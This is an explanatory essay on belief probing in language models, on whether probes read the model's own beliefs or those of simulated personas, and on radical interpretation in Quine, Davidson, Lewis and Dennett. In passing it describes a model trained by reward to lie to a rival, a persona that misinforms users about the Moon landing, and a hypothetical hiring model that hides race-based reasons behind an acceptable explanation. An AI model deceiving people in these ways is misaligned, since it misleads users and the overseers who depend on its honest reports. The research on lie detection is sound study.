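# Whose beliefs does a probe find? Underdetermination between a language model and the personas it simulates

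## What does it mean to look for a belief inside a language model?

Belief probing means trying to find out what a language model takes to be true by examining the numbers it computes rather than the text it writes. The text alone is a poor guide because a model can write in many voices. A model will answer yes when asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun, but no if it has been told to play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) start from this example in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and ask whether the role changes only the model's output or also what it internally represents as true.

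It is unclear which of the two statements, if either, is the model's belief. We would say of a human actor that the first is his belief and the second is acting, and that may be right for the model too. But an actor's friends can find out what he thinks about the Sun when he isn't performing, whereas a language model's default voice, the helpful assistant, was also trained into it by its developers. Researchers therefore look inside the model for something that stays the same when the voice changes. They do find internal features that seem to track truth, but it is hard to tell whether these reflect the beliefs of the model or of a persona it is simulating.

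### Tokens, layers and characters

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At every layer, an attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. From the last token's list at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

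An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In a real model, the list has thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Any information that affects the next word must pass through these activations, so researchers look for beliefs there.

In pre-training, the first of two training phases, developers feed the model the start of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure doesn't reward truth as such. A model that continues a flat-earther's blog post with sound astronomy has predicted badly. Some critics conclude that a next-word predictor cannot have beliefs at all, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track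 the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text.

In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the weights again so that the model's replies in a dialogue are helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to predict the people in a text to predict the text well. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story, a model needs some information about what each of them knows and wants. On this account, the network is like an author with many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Andreas (2022) had argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of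 whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that those representations then shape what it writes.

Here, a persona is a character the model speaks as, such as Aristotle or the default assistant. A represented speaker is someone whose opinion the model tracks without speaking as that person. Linda and David are represented speakers when the model narrates the story, but David becomes a persona if a user asks the model to answer as him.

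There is good evidence that models keep such records. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a sentence about what the pitcher contains, then tried to read from the model's activations whether the sentence was true in the story and whether Noor would think it true. They could read whether it was true from many attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). For Noor's view, most heads gave results no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy.

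Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing view in these stories as the model's own belief. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the labels recorded what was true in the fiction, and a reliable narrator's view would have matched them just as well.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." By swapping small parts of the activations between prompts, they found that the model stores the colour in one place and selects between Anna's view and reality in another, at the point where the question is asked. The place that stores the colour doesn't record whether it is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour. They take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief.

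### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that labels an activation, here as "true" or "false", without access to the text. The common kind, a linear probe, uses a single direction in activation space and a threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein explain the idea with imaginary activations that have only two dimensions.

Suppose the activation for "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" is (2, 1) and the activation for "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is (1, −1). One simple way to get a direction, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend, is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. With one statement of each kind this gives (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2). To project an activation on the direction, multiply the matching entries and add (this gives the projection up to a constant scale, which does not affect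 the verdicts):

- true statement: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- false statement: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1

If we set the threshold halfway, at 1.5, the probe classifies the first activation as "true" because it falls above the threshold, and the second as "false" because it falls below. Real probes work the same way, but their activations have thousands of entries and their training sets contain hundreds or thousands of statements. Researchers often fit the direction by logistic regression, which also converts the distance from the threshold into a probability.

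A second probe uses the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second entry, and the same threshold of 1.5. The two projections are 2 and 1, so this probe also gets both statements right, and the two probes are equally good on the training data. A third statement, "Human beings have exactly five senses", has the activation (2, −1). The first probe computes 2 − 2 = 0 and returns "false", while the second computes 2 and returns "true".

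Neither direction is labelled. One might track what the model believes and the other what most people believe, or neither might track anyone's beliefs.

### Three readings of a successful probe

Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements about how numbers compare, which countries cities are in and what Spanish words mean. They wanted to study how a model represents truth without also testing how much it knows. If a probe trained on such statements separates true from false almost perfectly in new statements of the same kind, there are at least three accounts of what it has found.

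The probe may read the model's own belief, which is what most people who train such probes want to find. It may instead read a simulated speaker's belief, the view of whatever persona or speaker the context leads the model to represent. Or it may read common opinion, a record of what people generally say is true, which would be very useful for predicting human text. All three are truth-like features, meaning represented properties that behave like truth on the test data. The table shows what each reading predicts for four statements, with Aristotle as the simulated speaker.

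| Statement | The model's own belief | Aristotle's belief | Common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four (settled truth) | true | true | true |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four (settled falsehood) | false | false | false |
| The Sun orbits the Earth (historical error) | false | true | false |
| Human beings have exactly five senses (popular misconception) | false | true | true |

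Aristotle argued that there are five senses, and physiologists add others, including balance and the sense of where one's limbs are. The first column rests on the assumption that the model agrees with current science. That assumption isn't justified in advance, because the probe was meant to test it.

A probe trained on the first two rows cannot separate the columns, because all three are the same in those rows. Labeling each statement by what the model believes gives the same labels as labeling it by what Aristotle believes, and the same activations with the same labels produce the same probe, whatever the researcher calls it. Adding ten thousand more settled facts doesn't help, because the columns are the same for those too. For the same reason, a high score on settled facts not used in training doesn't show whose beliefs the probe has found.

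The evidence here underdetermines what the model believes, which means that it fits two or more incompatible attributions of belief equally well. Underdetermination always depends on which evidence is available. The first two rows of the table fit three attributions, and the last two would distinguish between them. Indeterminacy is stronger, because it means that no fact makes one attribution right, even given all the evidence. The table gives no reason to think that the model's beliefs are indeterminate.

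Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels on the training data "perfect aliasing", and shows how misleading a probe trained on such data can be. In the experiment, a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a model by reward until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test, then fitted a truth probe on ally trials only, where the true bit and the prescribed answer always match. On rival trials, where they always differ, the probe scored 0.006, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

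It would be easy to conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. But a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the result shows that the true bit was still readable and not how much of the gain came from separating the labels. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it.)

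The problem also occurs outside artificial games. Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of a statement correlates with the probability of its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added, because after "The city of Paris is not in" a model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Someone who trained a probe only on the statements without "not" could mistake a detector of likely text for a detector of truth. Earlier probes may have had this kind of fault. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of one set of probes fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

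### Why not just add the other rows?

The obvious fix is to add historical errors and popular misconceptions to the training set. This helps, and can be decisive against a rival that the researcher has thought of, but it doesn't rule out the rivals that nobody has thought of. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easily verifiable online" as a property that goes along with truth on any usable dataset. The two new rows wouldn't separate this property from truth, since anyone can look up the facts about the Sun and the senses.

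The last row also raises a more awkward problem about labels. To add it, a researcher has to mark "Human beings have exactly five senses" as false, which is correct but may not be what the model believes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn common misconceptions. If this model has learned the one about the senses, a good belief probe should return "true", and training it to return "false" makes it worse at detecting what the model believes. Settled facts are attractive as training data because researchers can safely assume that the model believes the truth about them (a version of the principle of charity in philosophy). But Aristotle and the public also believe the truth in those cases, so they can't distinguish the model's beliefs from Aristotle's or the public's.

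One way around this is to take the labels from the assistant's answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and drop the questions on which the assistant gets the facts wrong. The definition is workable for their purpose, and they say openly that they chose it for safety reasons. But it picks out one persona's belief by stipulation and doesn't show that this belief is the model's.

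### What hangs on the answer

The first practical use of a belief probe is to check honesty. Lying usually means stating something one believes to be false, so a lie detector has to identify what the speaker believes. von Klinski and colleagues give a model the persona of a staunch conspiracy theorist and ask whether someone staged the 1969 Moon landing on a film set. The model answers that the government obviously did. If the probe reads the assistant's belief, it should flag that answer. If it reads the belief of whichever persona is active, the answer passes as sincere even though it misinforms the user. Researchers have usually trained such probes on data that do not distinguish these two possibilities.

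Honesty also matters in more ordinary settings. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends one and gives its reasons. An employer would want to know whether those were the real reasons, or whether the model had relied on the candidate's race and given a more acceptable explanation.

The other use is to learn what a model knows and people do not. Burns and colleagues set out to find what models know "distinct from what they say", partly because human raters cannot correct errors that they cannot detect. The main risk here is that the probe tracks common opinion. Such a probe would score well on settled facts, but on a question that no human can answer, it would only return what people would guess. Nobody could detect this failure by checking the probe's verdict, because nobody knows the right answer. Anyone who relies on the probe for such questions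 needs to work out beforehand which column of the table it reads.

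## How do philosophers work out what a stranger believes?

Long before anyone could train a probe, philosophers asked how to choose between rival attributions of belief to a person whose language no outsider speaks. Radical interpretation is the task of working out what such a person believes, wants and means from evidence that assumes none of the three. Herrmann and Levinstein list it beside decision theory as an established way to measure belief. They doubt that either will work unchanged on language models, where an interpreter has much less behaviour to observe than with a person, but much more access to the internals. Still, radical interpretation deals directly with the underdetermination that arises with probes.

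### Quine's field linguist

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is wholly unknown to her. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. To test it she has to ask "Gavagai?" on other occasions, with and without rabbits, and record whether he agrees. She must even guess which of his words means yes. (Quine suggests that she repeat the man's own remarks back to him and note how he answers.)

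Even if the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would agree to "A rabbit?", the linguist can't conclude that "gavagai" means rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit points at its parts too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a further test and Quine's answer to it. The linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes shows that the word covers the whole animal only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly, and the expression might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

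Quine concluded that no fact settles what the word refers to. In his second argument, about whole theories, two linguists accept the same physics and have both translated all the speaker's observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which people accept or reject according to what is in front of them. One linguist credits the speaker with the linguists' own physics, and the other credits him with an odder theory that has the same observable consequences. Noam Chomsky objected that this is the underdetermination found in every science. Physicists also choose between theories that fit the data, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about tables but leaves the choice between the two translations open, so translation is indeterminate as well as underdetermined.

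Whether the step is sound depends on which facts count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objected that Quine's conclusion follows only if the matched observation sentences are all the facts there are about translation, which is close to what Quine had to prove. Quine deliberately considered only behaviour. He thought it would be inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head, even if one could, because he was studying a shared language and not the inner workings of one speaker. Someone who does look inside has more facts to work with, but it isn't obvious in advance how many rival translations those facts would rule out.

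In practice, Quine's linguist writes "rabbit" in her dictionary. She assumes that the locals see the world roughly as she does, and if her translations make them say very silly things, she blames the translations. This is a form of the principle of charity. N. L. Wilson coined the term in 1959 for a narrower rule, that we should take a proper name to refer to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a version of Wilson's rule and distinguishes it sharply from the principles that Quine and his student Donald Davidson developed from it.

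### Why belief and meaning have to be solved together

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson gave charity a much larger role. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson started from two questions. The first was what someone would have to know to understand another person's speech, and his answer was a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. The second was what evidence could support that knowledge without presupposing the idea of meaning. For that he proposed the record of which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

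Suppose a woman holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining near her. An interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. But she holds it true partly because of what the words mean in her language and partly because of what she believes about the weather, and the interpreter observes only the combined result. He could work out her belief if he knew what the sentence meant, or its meaning if he knew her belief, but he doesn't know either.

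Many pairs of meaning and belief fit what a stranger says when it rains. She may mean that it is raining and believe it, or she may mean that the sun is shining and be reliably wrong about the weather. Observing her in more rain doesn't help, since she would say the same thing on either account.

Davidson's way out is to fix the beliefs provisionally and solve for the meanings:

1. The interpreter assumes that a woman standing in the rain believes that it is raining.
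2. This gives him a hypothesis about meaning: "Es regnet" is true in her language if and only if it is raining near her.
3. He checks the hypothesis on other occasions, and from many such sentences he works out what each word contributes.
4. Where the resulting theory makes her say something odd, he revises the meaning or the belief, whichever makes her easier to understand as a whole.

The third step helps rule out theories that pair sentences with the wrong facts. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true and grass is green, so it is correct that the German sentence is true if and only if grass is green. But the speaker also uses "Schnee" in other sentences, around snow and not around grass, and the theory has to derive when each of these sentences is true from the same small set of rules.

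The interpreter needs charity at step one and can't reach step two without it, because someone willing to attribute any belief whatsoever to the woman could give her words any meaning. That is why Davidson later told an interviewer that "charity" was a misnomer. The word suggests kindness, but the assumption is necessary for interpretation to start.

### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, put the problem in its most general form. An interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, past and present, including how he moves and what light and sound reach him. The interpreter also knows what Karl would have done had things gone differently. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them, and what the sentences of his language mean. We might learn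 that Karl accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" and still not know whether he believes that snow is white, because we might not know what the sentence means.

Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to illustrate this question, although no real interpreter will ever have such data. He presupposes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. If the physical facts leave any of these open, it is indeterminate.

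He uses six principles to get from the data to the unknowns. He takes them from what he calls our general theory of persons, a collection of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to each other, to evidence and to behaviour. Karl's having beliefs at all consists in some assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings fitting these principles more or less well.

| Principle | What it demands of an interpretation |
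|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the movements he makes |
| Truthfulness | He wants to utter a sentence only if it is true, and expects the same of others (he won't shout "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present) |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences |
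| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis admits that some of these may be redundant and that he may have overlooked others. He also disagrees with Davidson about the order of work. Davidson begins with the sentences that the speaker holds true, which in Lewis's opinion puts too much weight on language. Lewis would rather settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour and his life history, and treat his speech at that stage as one more kind of bodily movement. Only then would he work out what the words mean. (A subject whose only behaviour is text would give this first step very little to work on.)

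Lewis and Davidson also differ on charity. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. Taken crudely, this means giving Karl as many of our own beliefs as the other principles permit. Lewis thinks it would be more charitable to allow for mistakes. He would have us leave out beliefs Karl has had no reason to form and include the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training.

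More exactly, he requires a single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to belief, that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. He also requires a single set of basic values that yields roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. The match need only be rough because training can change a person's methods and values too. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

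Aristotle shows the difference. He could watch the Sun cross the sky and feel no movement under his feet. An interpreter who simply maximises true beliefs has to count Aristotle's astronomy as a cost and will be tempted by any translation that avoids it. An interpreter who follows Lewis expects the mistake. It would be unfair to leave Davidson with the crude version, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his mature principle as one of maximising intelligibility and not necessarily truth, so that he too will sometimes attribute a false belief because it makes better sense of the speaker. What Lewis adds is an account of which false beliefs to expect. (Researchers who train probes on settled facts rely on the crude version.)

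### One act, two explanations

An action can fit different beliefs if we assume different desires, just as an utterance can fit different beliefs if we assume different meanings. Davidson held that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences" (quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*). One of his examples is a cook who adds sage to a stew because she wants it to taste better and believes sage will do that. But a cook who wanted to ruin the stew and believed sage tastes foul would also add it.

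Decision theory makes the trade-off precise. Lewis asks that whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility of his options, given the beliefs and desires that we ascribe to him. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the value that Karl puts on each outcome by the probability he gives it if he acts that way, and add up the results. Lewis's sample of behaviour is Karl's arm going up. Suppose that it goes up in a village vote on whether to send money to a distant hospital, and that his is the deciding vote. Here are two interpretations of him:

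| | Kind Karl | Cruel Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Value he puts on the patients' recovery | 10 | 0 |
| Value he puts on their death | 0 | 10 |
| Probability of recovery if his arm goes up | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of recovery if it stays down | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of arm up | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Expected utility of arm down | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

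Kind Karl wants to cure the patients and thinks the money will help, while Cruel Karl wants them dead and thinks the money will kill them. Both raise an arm, and both prefer doing so by the same margin, so we can't tell them apart by asking how much trouble Karl would take to vote.

The trick generalises. The cruel interpretation comes from the kind one by swapping recovery and death everywhere, in the beliefs and in the desires. Lewis gave the general argument in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Take possible worlds that are alike in everything Karl does and everything he observes, and let π be a rule that swaps such worlds around. Give each world π(w) the probability and the value that w had before. The expected utility of an act a is the sum

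Σ P(w | a) × V(w)

where P(w | a) is the probability of world w if Karl does a, and V(w) is how much he values w. Swapping the worlds only changes the order in which we add the terms, so every act keeps its expected utility. Further observation of Karl's behaviour can never expose a swap of this kind, as long as it concerns things that he never gets to see.

Rationality in the thin sense, acting sensibly on whatever one believes and wants, therefore doesn't settle what Karl believes. Charity narrows the possibilities. Suppose Karl has read many reports of the hospital curing people. On the cruel interpretation, he has concluded from them that it kills people. No inductive method that leads from our evidence to our beliefs would also lead from those reports to that conclusion, so the cruel interpretation fails Lewis's test. It fails because the belief is unreasonable, and the belief would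 be unreasonable even if the hospital had secretly started poisoning its patients and the belief were true.

### When do rival interpretations disagree?

Some interpretations that seem to be rivals are equivalent. Readings of 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit give the same temperature, because a fixed rule (multiply by 1.8 and add 32) converts one into the other. Davidson thought that much of Quine's indeterminacy was like this. In an example reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both interpretations. As long as the second interpreter applies the same shift throughout, the two will agree on which sentences are true.

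In Davidson's other example, a woman often calls things "blue" that most people call green, including emeralds. Her interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue", so that her belief about emeralds is true but her vocabulary is unusual. Or he can decide that she means blue, so that her vocabulary is normal but her belief is false. Davidson held that nothing in the world makes either choice the right one, and again compared this to measuring temperature on different scales.

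Here the comparison is weaker. "20 Celsius" and "68 Fahrenheit" are the same answer to the question of how warm the room is. "She thinks it is green" and "She thinks it is blue" are different answers to the question of what colour she thinks the emerald is. Davidson could reply that each answer comes in a package with a meaning for "blue", and that one can convert the packages into each other. That is true, but it doesn't help anybody who only wants to know what she believes. (In a real case it would be sensible to see whether she sorts emeralds with grass or with the sky. Many apparent cases of indeterminacy are probably just cases where nobody has done the sorting.)

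So indeterminacy is harmless unless the rival interpretations disagree about what the subject thinks. It would be very harmful in Karl's case if nothing could settle whether he is kind or cruel.

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. He grants that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine what their words refer to, so the reference of "gavagai" can remain undetermined. He also grants that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he does not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. Anyone who proved that the known principles allow this, he writes, "will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

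He rightly calls this a credo, since he gives no argument that the missing constraint always exists. It has some force, because the principles summarize what everybody already knows about persons. If two interpretations satisfy the principles and one is plainly absurd, the summary has left something out. But when neither is absurd, an interpreter who adds a constraint only to break the tie is presenting a choice as a discovery. A new constraint needs independent support from the rest of our understanding of belief.

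Lewis conceded more nine years later in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he argues that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. The state still counts as storing that number in a defective machine where it does something else. In the same way, Karl has the beliefs assigned to him by the scheme that works best for his kind, even if another scheme would suit Karl alone better.

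If several schemes tie for best but conflict, Lewis says Karl's attitudes are indeterminate where the schemes disagree. We may then credit Karl only with what the tied schemes agree on or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns. This doesn't contradict the credo, since the best available schemes may all be imperfect. Lewis also recognizes that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and that different choices could lead us to assign him different beliefs.

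### Natural properties

Lewis proposed naturalness as a missing constraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" to interpretation. Suppose that by "green" Karl means grue, which applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. Everything he has said so far fits this meaning as well as the ordinary one. Lewis answers that green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, and that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it uses properties that mark real resemblances.

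Lewis needed naturalness partly because of an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam held that even an ideal theory of the world has countless interpretations that make it true, each connecting its words to things in a different way. Adding a sentence to the theory to specify which connection is right doesn't help, because the new sentence needs interpreting too. If Lewis is right, naturalness is a feature of the world rather than another sentence, and it favours some interpretations whatever anyone writes down.

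In "New Work", Lewis applies naturalness to belief through charity. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green, but not grue, so a charitable interpreter ascribes the first expectation. Likewise, the interpreter ascribes a basic desire for long life rather than a desire for long life that makes a bizarre exception for people born on a Monday.

Lewis takes it as a primitive fact that some properties are perfectly natural, so he has little to offer a critic who doubts it. People also often think about unnatural categories, such as weekends and taxable income, so naturalness can only be one consideration among several.

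J. Robert G. Williams rebuilt the theory in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), partly to explain why naturalness should matter. His account has three layers. Perceptions and intentions get their content first, from the functions of the states involved. Beliefs and desires come next, and the correct interpretation of them is the one that makes the subject most reasonable, given what she perceives and does. The meanings of words come last and depend on the beliefs and conventions of the people who use them.

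By "reasonable" Williams means more than coherent. Cruel Karl is coherent, and so is a Karl who acts exactly like his neighbours but thinks that nothing exists beyond the small region of the universe he will ever interact with. Williams rules out such interpretations because the beliefs are bad ones to hold on Karl's evidence. His account doesn't need a separate rule about naturalness, which matters where good reasoning depends on it, as in generalising from past emeralds to future ones. This theory is better motivated than a bare preference for natural properties, but it requires an account of what is reasonable, and where that is unsettled the interpretation may be too.

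### Are the beliefs really there?

Daniel Dennett's method, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess program this way, expecting it to defend its queen without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict extensively and reliably with this method is a believer in the full sense.

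This makes him an interpretationist. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that no particular internal part, such as one neuron, has to correspond to each belief. On this view, a search for the place where a belief is stored could fail even though the subject has the belief. Lewis, by contrast, thinks a good scheme of interpretation should identify at least some attitudes with physical states of the subject, so on his view there would be internal states for such a search to find.

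The usual objection to interpretationism is that it makes beliefs depend on what the interpreter finds useful. If to believe something is only to be usefully described as believing it, then even a thermostat may have beliefs.

Dennett's best reply, in "Real Patterns" (1991), is that a pattern is really present in some data if the data can be described in less space than a point-by-point list would take. His argument can be illustrated with a grid of 100 by 100 black or white dots that form regular stripes, except that 1% of the dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits, at one bit per dot. Describing the stripes takes only a few bits, and giving the positions of the 100 exceptions takes about 14 bits each, or 1,400 in all. This shorter description exists whether or not anyone has noticed the stripes. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in the same way. Someone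 who knows that a woman wants to catch the 8:15 train and believes it leaves from platform two can predict many of her movements, which a physicist could predict only by an enormous calculation. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat gains almost nothing, because a description of its mechanism is already short.

The reply answers the charge of fiction, but it allows two interpretations to be equally good. One observer may describe a noisy grid as a simple pattern with many exceptions, and another as a complicated pattern with few, and the two descriptions may have the same total length. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could likewise attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that made one of them right. Lewis needn't object, because an interpretation with exceptions is imperfect, and he had already allowed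 for competing compromises.

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that is a harder case for Dennett. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length, and looks up what to say. Beliefs would explain its conversation as easily as they explain a person's, yet most people feel that it has no beliefs. One answer is that nobody could build the machine, because its lookup table would have more entries than the universe has atoms. The other is to let the interpreter look at the mechanism, as Lewis already allows, and to deny that anything that merely looks up its answers has beliefs. This second answer excludes the machine, but anyone who gives it must accept that behaviour alone doesn't settle who has beliefs, and must say which inner workings are good enough for belief.

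## Does logical consistency single out the model's beliefs?

Lewis's interpreter couldn't work out what Karl believes just by requiring Karl's beliefs and desires to fit together, because the cruel interpretation fits together as well as the kind one. Burns and colleagues hoped that logic would do better with a language model. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was the first serious attempt to find a model's beliefs without labels, which only record what the researcher thinks. It instead uses the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, which any sensible set of beliefs should obey.

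### How the method works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by completing it twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each text.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then does the same with the "No" activations. Both groups now have the same average, so the final word alone no longer separates them.

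The probe is linear, with a direction θ and a constant b, and the logistic function σ turns its score for a normalised activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the output for the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

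- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly but give no information, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one output is near 0. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05.

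| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says yes if the result is above 0.5. In the first row the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

But a high output might mean "false" rather than "true". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p, and falsehood obeys the rule for negation just as well as truth does. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so a little labelled information did come in at the end. They also describe a way to avoid this. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement.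 The group that the joint statement falls into is then the "false" group. (This assumes that the model treats "and" as meaning and. Someone who reads every "true" as "false" can explain the same outputs by taking "and" to mean or, much as Quine's linguist could mistranslate "is the same as".)

### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, article topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model gives the higher probability when asked, after a correction for any general preference for one of the answers. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot answers 67.2%. These averages exclude the model T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the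 gap between zero-shot answers and that probe.

A four-point gain is modest, but the method was meant for cases where a model's answers are unreliable. Burns and colleagues ran an initial test of such a case. Before each question, they inserted a list of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues point out that the strange format may have caused the drop, because a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the model's output. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

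A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews did about as well on the other datasets as probes trained on those datasets. This makes it unlikely that CCS was only picking up quirks of a single dataset.

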